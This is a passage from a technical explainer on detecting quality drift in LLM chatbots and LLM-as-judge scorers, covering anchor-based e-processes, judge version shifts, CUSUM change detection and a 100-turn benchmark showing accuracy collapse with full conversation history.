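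The stitched formula would give ±0.60 from the ten human scores alone, if people check turns at random and the expected quality doesn't change. At turn 10,000, the roughly 1,000 human scores alone would give ±0.043 with an estimated variance, narrower than the ±0.056 from using the judge's scores as well. As with the corrections for a fixed number of turns, the judge narrows the interval only if its scores are close enough to the human ones.

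Random audits are therefore better suited to monitoring a chatbot across thousands of turns from many conversations than to evaluating a single 100-turn conversation. In a live conversation, the human scores may also arrive hours after the reply. Ao and colleagues extend their guarantee to delayed audits, but these audits provide no new information about the judge's bias until the scores arrive.

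## A falling score with two possible causes: the system changed or the judge did

An alarm on a running score means the judge's scores have fallen, which can happen even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Most judge models run on a provider's servers, and the provider can update them without notice. An update adds the same error to every later score. If a judge becomes 0.1 stricter after turn 60 of a 100-turn conversation, the plain average at turn 100 is 0.04 too low, and an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.1 is almost the full 0.1 too low.

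*Who Drifted: the System or the Judge?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes an update to the judge from a real decline in the chatbot by having the judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of items with known human labels.

### How often judges change, and by how much

*LLM Judges as Raters* had old and new versions of judge models score the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Of the five version changes, three lowered the average score, by up to 133 points, and two raised it, by up to 125. A school that switched its judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would see its average drop by 133 points even if its students wrote as well as before.

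Those versions had different names, so a careful team could have noticed the switch, but other changes happen under the same name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve their models, and recorded the probability of each possible first word fragment of the answer. In just over four months they found more than 30 likely changes, almost all in models whose weights anyone can download and host. Even a dated model name doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) is about endpoints whose serving configuration changes while the provider still considers the model the same.

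This kind of monitoring shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters for scoring. Chauvin and colleagues' test can pick up a single step of further training, which may leave a judge's scores practically unchanged. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares whole answers to a fixed set of prompts over time, which doesn't measure a judge's strictness either. To find out how far the scores have moved, evaluators need to have the judge score something whose value hasn't changed.

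### Re-scoring items that stay the same

Li's method has two monitors. The main one follows live traffic and looks only for falling quality, separately for each combination of topic and scoring criterion. A cheap judge scores every reply, a stronger judge scores a random 30% of them, and the method uses the stronger judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's. The main monitor treats the stronger judge as correct, so a change in that judge can set it off.

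The second monitor checks the strong judge against anchors, a fixed set of replies that humans have already labelled. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth live reply, the monitor picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. It then subtracts the human label from the judge's score, which gives a gap between −1 and 1, and rescales the gap to between 0 and 1, for example by adding 1 and halving the result.

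Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores all the anchors, and the average rescaled gap becomes the baseline. The baseline includes any constant bias, so a judge that has always scored too high doesn't trigger an alarm.

For each criterion, Li runs one e-process for a stricter judge and one for a more lenient judge. Each starts at 1 and rarely grows large if the judge hasn't changed. After each anchor, the two change by the factors

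stricter: 1 + λ × (baseline − gap)

more lenient: 1 + λ × (gap − baseline)

where the system chooses λ from earlier gaps. Five criteria in two directions make ten e-processes. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 10%, each can have a rate of 1%, so the alarm goes off when any of them reaches 100.

Suppose the original judge scored the anchors 0.05 above the human labels on average, which gives a baseline of 0.525 after rescaling. An update then lowers its scores by 0.15, so the average gap falls to −0.10, or 0.45 after rescaling. With λ = 1, the e-process for a stricter judge grows by a typical factor of 1.075 per anchor and reaches 100 after about 64 anchors. At one anchor for every five live replies, that takes about 320 replies, or somewhat more if the gaps are noisy.

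Li calls the baseline exact, which is true only if an unchanged judge always gives the same anchor the same score. The judge did so in Li's experiments because they replayed stored scores. If a live judge's score for the same reply typically varies by 0.1, a baseline from one pass over 200 anchors would be off by about 0.007. That error is small compared with the changes Li studied, but it would cause a false alarm if the monitor ran long enough. Scoring the anchors several times at the start reduces this error.

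### Choosing between "none", "system" and "judge"

| Alarms | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Neither monitor raises an alarm | none |
| Main alarm, with no anchor alarm before it or within the guard window after it | system |
| Anchor alarm alone, before the main alarm, or within the guard window after it | judge |

The guard window is a waiting period, counted in live replies. If the window is 300 replies and the main alarm goes off at reply 600, the wait ends at reply 900. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off at reply 850, and "system" if it hasn't gone off by reply 900.

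The rule works because the two monitors respond to different things. An anchor gap depends only on the anchor, its human label and the current judge. If the chatbot gets worse, all three stay the same, so any alarm from the anchor monitor is false. Li proves that the probability of wrongly blaming the judge is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and whatever guard window is used.

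A change in the judge affects both monitors, since the same judge scores the anchors and the live replies. If the anchor alarm doesn't come before the main alarm or soon after it, the verdict is "system" even though only the judge has changed. More frequent anchors and a longer guard window make this mistake rarer. A more sensitive main monitor makes it more common, because it reacts to the distorted scores sooner.

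In one test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a guard window of 50. With 50 anchors and one reading every 20 replies, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on another. With 200 anchors and a reading every five replies, it made this error in no runs on the first dataset and five on the second.

Li counts any change in the live traffic as a change in the system. If users start asking harder questions and the scores fall, the verdict is "system" even though neither the chatbot nor the judge has changed.

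### Two real changes on two datasets

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings on five criteria, and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) with human ratings on four. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each condition had 60 runs, and each run was a stream of 1,200 items with a change after item 300. The main settings were 200 anchors and one reading every five items.

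In the first real change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge. The new judge comes from a smaller product line, though Li calls the switch a silent version update. It raised the average score by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five HelpSteer2 criteria and by 0.03 to 0.07 on all four TL;DR criteria. The method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR. It never attributed the change to the system, but this is a weak test because the monitor looks only for falling quality and the new judge raised scores. With 50 anchors and a reading every 20 items, the method detected the change in only 7% of runs on each dataset.

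The second change is a better test because it lowered the scores. Li kept the same judge model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the HelpSteer2 criteria and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. The table covers 120 runs per dataset. In half of them only the judge changed, and in the other half the replies also got worse. The answer "judge" counts as correct in both halves.

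| Guard window | Wrongly blamed on the system, HelpSteer2 | Wrongly blamed on the system, TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the longest window, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all runs on TL;DR. Li gives the TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the paper's own table contains only 120 such runs. Attribution was better on TL;DR because the stricter prompt moved the scores further, which sped up the anchor alarm. The longer window didn't increase false verdicts against the judge, but it can delay a "system" verdict by up to 300 items.

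When only the replies got worse, the method correctly returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. Most of the other runs returned "none". The method wrongly returned "judge" in two runs on each dataset.

All 60 runs of a condition draw on the same stored scores, so they show how reliably the method detects one particular change, not how it would do on 60 different updates. Li also created the decline in the replies artificially, by replacing items in one topic with ones that the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high.

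### Simpler detectors, and what the monitoring costs

Li compared the anchor e-processes with two older methods on the same anchor readings. The first is a rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default. It compares the average of recent gaps with the baseline and repeats the test at the 5% level after every reading. The second, Page–Hinkley, dates from 1954. It adds up deviations from the usual level and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, which Li set using 60 streams without a change.

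| Method | False alarms, HelpSteer2 / TL;DR | Lenient version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor e-processes | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams because it doesn't correct for repeated testing. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low, but on HelpSteer2 it detected the lenient version no more often than it raised false alarms. The 97% for the e-processes seems to conflict with the 60 of 60 runs above, probably because this table excludes alarms raised before the change, as two of the 60 were.

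Li measures cost relative to having the strong judge score every live item. The main configuration costs about 0.64 of that: 0.125 for the cheap judge, 0.30 for the strong judge's live scores, 0.20 for the anchors, and a small extra amount while the system waits for a verdict. A cheaper configuration costs 0.21 but missed the decline in the replies in 95% of runs.

These figures leave out the cost of human labels. At Li's prices, the main configuration saves about 0.056 cents per live item. If a human label costs 20 cents, as in Ao and colleagues' example, labeling 200 anchors costs 40 dollars, and it takes about 71,000 live items to save that much. But the main reason to use anchors is to show whether the judge has changed, which having the strong judge score everything wouldn't do.

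### What the human labels are needed for

A team can detect a change in the judge without the human labels, by comparing the judge's new scores on the anchors with its stored old ones. Each anchor's label is the same before and after, so it cancels out when the baseline is subtracted from the current average gap. The result is half the difference between the judge's new and old average scores on the anchors.

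Comparing the judge's new scores on the anchors with its old ones would often be faster than comparing them with human labels, because a judge usually agrees more closely with its earlier self than with people. If the standard deviation across anchors is 0.3 for the gap to the human labels and 0.15 for the gap to the old scores, the second comparison needs only about a quarter as many readings. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this kind of check on known switches between versions. Re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

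Human labels help after the alarm, when a team must decide whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one and how to correct its scores. Correcting with 100 human-scored essays for each version reduced the false drop from 133 points to 0.1 on average, though a single correction was typically off by 6.6 points.

The labels can also become outdated, which Li lists as a limitation. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes by Chatbot Arena users who did not know which models had written the answers. The models did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In 2024, the better model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People had become harder to satisfy,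 but their preferences between answers had changed little.

If a provider updates a judge to match these higher standards, the anchors will correctly show that the judge has changed, but adjusting its scores to match the 2023 labels would make them less accurate for current users. If the judge stays the same while users become more demanding, the anchors will show no change. Li recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically.

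### When the anchors don't represent the traffic

Rescoring the anchors shows how the judge has changed on those texts, which may differ from how it has changed on live replies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new judges score 48 anchor research proposals and a larger pool of similar proposals, and reported the shifts in standard deviations of the scores.

| Change of judge | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the larger pool |
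| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

The anchors measured the shift correctly for Qwen, overstated it for Gemma and understated it for GPT. Half of them were deliberately clean or flawed examples, so a random sample of real traffic might have been more accurate. The subject area also matters. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that changes to a judge's scoring guide can reduce its accuracy by up to 27.9% in the area where a team uses it, while leaving its benchmark results intact.

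A change that affects only one topic is also hard to detect. Li pools the anchors from all topics, and the time to an alarm grows roughly with the inverse square of the average shift. If the stricter prompt had affected only one of six equally common topics, the average shift would be a sixth as large and the alarm would take about 36 times as long. On HelpSteer2, that would be about 13,000 items instead of 370.

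The anchor monitor also tracks only averages, so it can miss other changes in how a judge scores. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2, the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the two shifts partly cancelled in the average. If a judge started giving every reply its former average score, it would never trigger the anchor alarm, and the main score would stay flat however bad the replies became.

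Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking the spread and order of the anchor scores before using a new judge. They would reject a judge that gives more than half of the anchors the same score. If the order has changed by more than repeated scoring would explain, they would re-score the old items with the new judge, because correcting the average cannot restore the order. The check takes about 200 calls to the judge. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the rule's diagnosis for GPT-5.5 held up on the larger pool.

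### Simultaneous changes, and turns of one conversation

If the chatbot and the judge both change, the correct verdict in Li's scheme is "judge", because a team can't trust the main alarm once the judge has changed. But that verdict doesn't show whether the chatbot changed too. In 53 of the 110 HelpSteer2 runs that count as correct above, the replies had also become worse. After a "judge" verdict, a team therefore has to recalibrate the judge and check the recent replies again. This is also worthwhile after a false anchor alarm, since a real decline could have caused the main alarm.

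Li's streams consist of separate items, not turns of one conversation. At one anchor every five turns, a 100-turn conversation provides only 20 readings. The stricter prompt on TL;DR was the faster of the two real changes to detect, and detecting it typically took 205 items. The method therefore suits a service that can pool readings from many conversations.

Re-scoring the anchors also can't detect a judge whose strictness depends on the position of the turn, as it seemed to in EYT-Bench. If a judge is stricter in later turns, scores fall in every long conversation, but the anchors get the same scores as before. If this sets off the main alarm, the verdict is "system". Adding late turns with their full history to the anchors wouldn't help, because the judge would be equally strict with them every time, including in the baseline.

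## What one 100-turn conversation can reveal: the CDR-Stream experiment

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) followed three language models through 100-turn conversations, using questions with exact answers. A program can mark every reply to such questions right or wrong, so any fall in accuracy beyond chance reflects a real change in the replies, not in the judge. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) had already found an average performance drop of 39% across six tasks when a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece, but those conversations were much shorter.

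Şenol also asked whether a monitor without access to the answers would have detected the fall, and how large a fall must be to be detectable in a single conversation.

### The same questions with and without the history

In Şenol's benchmark, CDR-Stream, the model tracks something that changes at every turn, such as a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the contents of laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones. In each message, the user reports new events and asks one question. For example, the user might report in turn 7 that warehouse B received 40 crates of a part, and ask in turn 8 how many crates of that part the warehouse now holds.

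Each model went through 30 conversations in two versions. In the full-history version, it saw all earlier messages and its own replies, including any wrong ones. In the other version, it saw only the new message and a correct summary of the current state, which a program supplied in place of the history.

Accuracy could also fall because the questions got harder over the 100 turns. Şenol therefore defined 12 difficulty levels and tested each model on single questions beforehand to find the levels at which it got 75–92% right ("easy") or 35–65% right ("hard"). For each model, the questions stayed easy in six conversations and hard in another six. In the remaining 18, the difficulty changed at turns fixed in advance.

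| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

In the conversations where every question was easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary, so the collapse can't be due to harder questions.

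The accuracy of 0.6 in the first five turns probably already includes some of the loss. Four of the five kinds of conversation start with easy questions and one starts with hard ones, so accuracy in the middle of the target ranges would have been about 0.77.

Accuracy may fall because mistakes in the model's picture of the state accumulate. If a model misses a delivery at turn 4, every later answer about that warehouse can be wrong. With a 10% chance per turn of a mistake that spoils all later answers, accuracy would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 in about 17 turns, which is roughly what happened. But accuracy would then keep falling towards zero, whereas GPT-4o-mini still got 8% right in turns 81–100. Some questions may be about parts of the state that the model still has right, or may be easy to guess.

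The experiment can't show what caused the collapse, because the summary shortens the text, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies a correct state all at once. Şenol tested the effect of the replies separately in a smaller study of 48 maths problems, each revealed over four to nine turns. Removing the model's own replies but keeping all user messages raised final success from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini and from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B. For Llama 4 Scout, the rise from 85% to 96% was not statistically significant. A model's own replies can therefore reduce success in short tasks, but CDR-Stream didn't test removing only the replies, so how much they contributed to the 100-turn collapse is unknown.

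### Signals that looked fine while accuracy collapsed

The right answers usually aren't available for a deployed system, so Şenol tested three signals that don't require them. Consistency is how often three answers to the same message agree. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps of the model's reasoning, as scored by another language model. Stability is how similar the three written solutions are. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o-mini with the full history. It was the only model for which Şenol could afford all the repeated answers.

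| Measure | Early turns | Late turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Most of the decline in consistency came long after most of the accuracy was lost. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. If a model has warehouse B at 60 crates when it holds 100, it can subtract 15 correctly three times and give the same wrong answer each time. An alarm for falling consistency would not go off in this case, and an alarm for any change in consistency wouldn't show whether the replies had become better or worse.

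### CUSUM and the missing baseline

Şenol also ran several standard change detectors on these signals and on accuracy itself. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. Like the Page–Hinkley test, it adds up deviations from a baseline until the sum passes a limit. Adapted to a score that may fall, the formula in Lombard and Hawkins (2019), *CUSUM Average Run Length*, is

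D_t = max(0, D_(t−1) + (baseline − score)/standard deviation − r)

The sum D starts at zero. The reference value r is a small allowance, subtracted at every turn so that ordinary noise doesn't build up.

For the chatbot whose replies deserve 0.7, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.2 and r = 0.5, a score of 0.7 lowers the sum by 0.5, though never below zero. A score of 0.5 is one standard deviation below the baseline, so it raises the sum by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a limit of 5, if the score the replies deserve falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and stays there, the alarm goes off after about 10 turns on average. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once in 930 turns, or in roughly one of ten 100-turn conversations.

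A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays true alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies this trade-off within a single answer, where the change to detect is when a model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM reacted 11 to 13 word fragments after that point, compared with 31 for a simpler detector. The CUSUM figure counts only the cases it caught.

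All of this depends on knowing the baseline and the standard deviation. According to Lombard and Hawkins, a CUSUM that uses estimates instead can behave very differently from its design unless the estimates come from many hundreds of readings. A 100-turn conversation has too few. They recommend a self-starting version that needs as few as three initial readings and updates the baseline with each new one. It assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the process is stable at first.

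With the full history, accuracy in CDR-Stream was never stable. If a team used the first 30 turns of a GPT-4o-mini conversation as its baseline, the averages above imply a baseline of about 0.26, because most of the collapse happens within those turns. Later accuracy of 0.09 is only about 0.4 standard deviations lower. With r = 0.5, the average change in the CUSUM per turn would be negative, so it would usually stay near zero while the model got nine out of ten answers wrong. A self-starting version would also include the decline in its baseline.

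Other conversations can't serve as a baseline if they decline in the same way. Şenol had planned to set the alarm limits from conversations of constant difficulty, but accuracy collapsed in those too. In most set-ups, no alarm limit on accuracy kept false alarms to the intended 5%. Alarms based on the other signals detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

The collapse was large enough to see in one conversation. A team that could mark the model's answers, and knew from separate tests that it gets about 80% of these questions right, would notice the drop to 10% within a few turns. Smaller changes are harder to detect, even with a known baseline and exact marking.

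### The smallest drop that a window can show

Şenol derives a limit for a simple monitor that tracks the share of correct answers in the last W turns. The monitor can pool m conversations at the same turn, for a total of n = m × W answers. Let p_0 be the accuracy before the change and p_1 the accuracy after it. Each answer is scored 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is σ_0 = √(p_0·(1 − p_0)) before the change and σ_1 = √(p_1·(1 − p_1)) after it. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the share correct is σ_0/√n before the change and σ_1/√n after it.

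For a 5% false-alarm rate at a single check, the alarm line has to be 1.645 standard deviations below the old accuracy:

line = p_0 − 1.645·σ_0/√n

To catch the change 80% of the time, the new accuracy has to be at least 0.84 of the new standard deviations below that line:

p_1 ≤ line − 0.84·σ_1/√n

Combining the two gives the smallest detectable drop:

p_0 − p_1 ≥ (1.645·σ_0 + 0.84·σ_1)/√n

Suppose accuracy starts at 0.8 and the window covers 20 turns of one conversation. Then σ_0 is 0.4, and the line is at 0.8 − 1.645 × 0.4/√20, or about 0.65. If accuracy falls to 0.56, σ_1 is about 0.50 and 0.84 × 0.50/√20 is about 0.09. Since 0.56 + 0.09 is 0.65, an accuracy of 0.56 is just low enough to detect, and the smallest detectable drop is 0.24. It shrinks to 0.10 with six pooled conversations and 0.05 with eighteen.

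The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is slightly optimistic for 20 answers. An alarm set at 13 or fewer correct answers would go off 8.7% of the time even without a drop in accuracy, so the threshold has to be 12 or fewer. With that threshold, an exact calculation gives a smallest detectable drop of about 0.27.

A live monitor also checks more than once. If it checks every turn from turn 34, where the difficulty first changes, to turn 100, it makes 67 checks. Dividing the 5% equally among them replaces 1.645 with about 3.18 and raises the three limits to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. This is stricter than necessary because the windows overlap, but a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5 would raise the single-check limit for one conversation from 0.24 to about 0.40.

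A longer window helps, but a 100-turn conversation is too short for the monitor to detect a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 at a single check. That would take about 109 answers from after the change.

Judging errors further raise the smallest drop in true accuracy that one conversation can reveal. With the judge from the correction example, whose pass rate changes by only three quarters as much as true accuracy, it would be 0.32 instead of 0.24.

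### Pooling conversations

The formula applies only to a fixed threshold on a window average, but a CUSUM can also accumulate evidence over more than 20 turns, so Şenol simulated the actual detectors. The simulated answers were 80% correct until turn 34 or 51, when accuracy dropped. The last column of the table shows the drop that the detectors caught within 33 turns in 80% of simulations.

| Conversations pooled | Formula, one check | Formula, 67 checks | Simulation |
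| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The scheduled changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so a monitor of one conversation would miss most of them. This matches the results for the state-summary conversations, where accuracy fell only when the questions got harder. A CUSUM with rules fixed in advance detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. Its settings also limited detection by preventing any alarm before turn 40. Şenol later removed this restriction, and the revised CUSUM detected 14 of the 18 changes for Llama but also raised an alarm in 3 of 12 conversations without a change.

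Pooling the conversations worked better. Şenol combined the six conversations of each kind and ran a CUSUM on their average accuracy at each turn. It detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. It also raised a false alarm in one of Gemma's two pooled streams without a change, but in neither of Llama's.

Two streams are far too few to verify a 5% false-alarm rate, as Şenol points out. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n streams is (1 − f)^n. Even at a rate of 78%, two streams would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time, so two streams without one rule out only rates above 78% at 95% confidence. Twelve such streams rule out rates above 22%. To establish a rate below 5% with the same confidence, a team would need 59 unchanged streams with no false alarms, or 354 conversations in pools of six. Gemma's one false alarm doesn't prove that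 the rate is too high either, since a method with a true rate of 5% would produce at least one false alarm in two streams about 10% of the time.

The simulations have a similar weakness, because their alarm limits came from 12 unchanged streams. One false alarm in 12 is 8.3%, so meeting a 5% target required a limit that none of the 12 exceeded. But if a team sets the limit just above the highest of 12 values, a new unchanged stream will exceed it about 8% of the time on average.

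Pooling also changes what the monitor can detect. Averaging at the same turn number is useful if conversations tend to decline at the same point, as they did here. When a software update takes effect, conversations would be at many different turns, so a team would have to pool them by time instead. As with anchors pooled from all topics, pooling dilutes a problem in only one conversation, and the average doesn't show which one.

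### Detection times in a longer stream

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested CUSUM on much longer streams. A safety classifier scores how harmful each user prompt looks, and CUSUM monitors these scores for a shift. In one simulation, a small share of the scores came from a distribution meant to represent reworded harmful prompts. CUSUM took 931 prompts to raise an alarm when that share was 4%, and 88 prompts when it was 12%.

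An exponentially weighted average that gave each new score a weight of 5% was about as fast, taking 917 and 97 prompts. A third monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 scores with an earlier sample. At 12%, it detected only 55% of the shifts and took 1,421 prompts. Methods that accumulate evidence over time are better suited to small, lasting changes than methods that look only at one short window.

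If one prompt corresponds to one turn, the 4% shift would take more than nine 100-turn conversations to detect, and the 12% shift would be detected within one conversation only if it began in the first dozen turns. This comparison is loose because Leong set the alarm limits for streams of 5,000 prompts, and a limit set for 100 turns could be lower and trigger an alarm sooner. The prompts were also separate items with no shared history, unlike the turns of a conversation.

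The detection times are rough. Leong drew the shifted scores from a simplified distribution based on one classifier, not from classifier outputs, and started every detector at the exact moment of the change. The test used 50 unchanged streams and 20 shifted streams for each share, instead of the planned 500 and 100. CUSUM raised false alarms in 3 of the 50 unchanged streams (6%), which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

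It is also unclear how well CUSUM works on the ordinary variety in what users write. Leong tested it on a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and multi-turn chats. In one run, CUSUM raised a false alarm in practically every stream, but in another run of nominally the same experiment, its false-alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not find out why the runs differed and makes no claim about CUSUM's robustness.

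### How far the CDR-Stream results extend

The three models in CDR-Stream are old or small by 2026 standards, partly because the design requires questions that a model sometimes gets wrong. Şenol also tried a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest available questions were too easy for it. Stronger models might therefore go much longer than 20 turns without collapsing on these tasks, or might collapse only on harder ones.

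Other studies find that newer models still get worse over several turns, though usually less drastically. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users changed their requests during the conversation. The tests included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% of its single-turn level. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports a fall from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10 for gpt-oss-120b, and from 72% to 6% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The models had to satisfy more constraints as the conversation went on, so the task itself became harder.

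In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. A judge assigned those scores, and stricter judging on follow-up questions could account for part of the drop. CDR-Stream avoids this problem only because its questions have a single numerical answer, so it doesn't show how quickly advice, explanations or emotional support get worse in a long conversation.

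The evidence is also stronger for the collapse than for the monitoring results. Şenol settled on the main comparison, between the full history and the state summary, before computing any results from the main run. Over all 100 turns, the summary raised accuracy by 0.55 for Llama and 0.59 for Gemma (p < 0.001 for both). Şenol did much of the detector work after seeing how the first versions performed. For example, the CUSUM was revised because an earlier version couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. Confirming that the revised version works would require new data.

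Şenol suggests another monitor, which the study didn't test. It would ask the same question again without the history and compare the two answers. On easy questions after turn 20, the model was right at most 14% of the time with the history and at least 82% of the time with a summary of the current state instead. The two answers must therefore have differed in at least two thirds of those turns, so comparing them over a handful of turns would reveal the problem even if nobody knew the right answers. But this calculation assumes the summary is correct, and a system that has a correct summary could send it with every message and avoid most of the decline.
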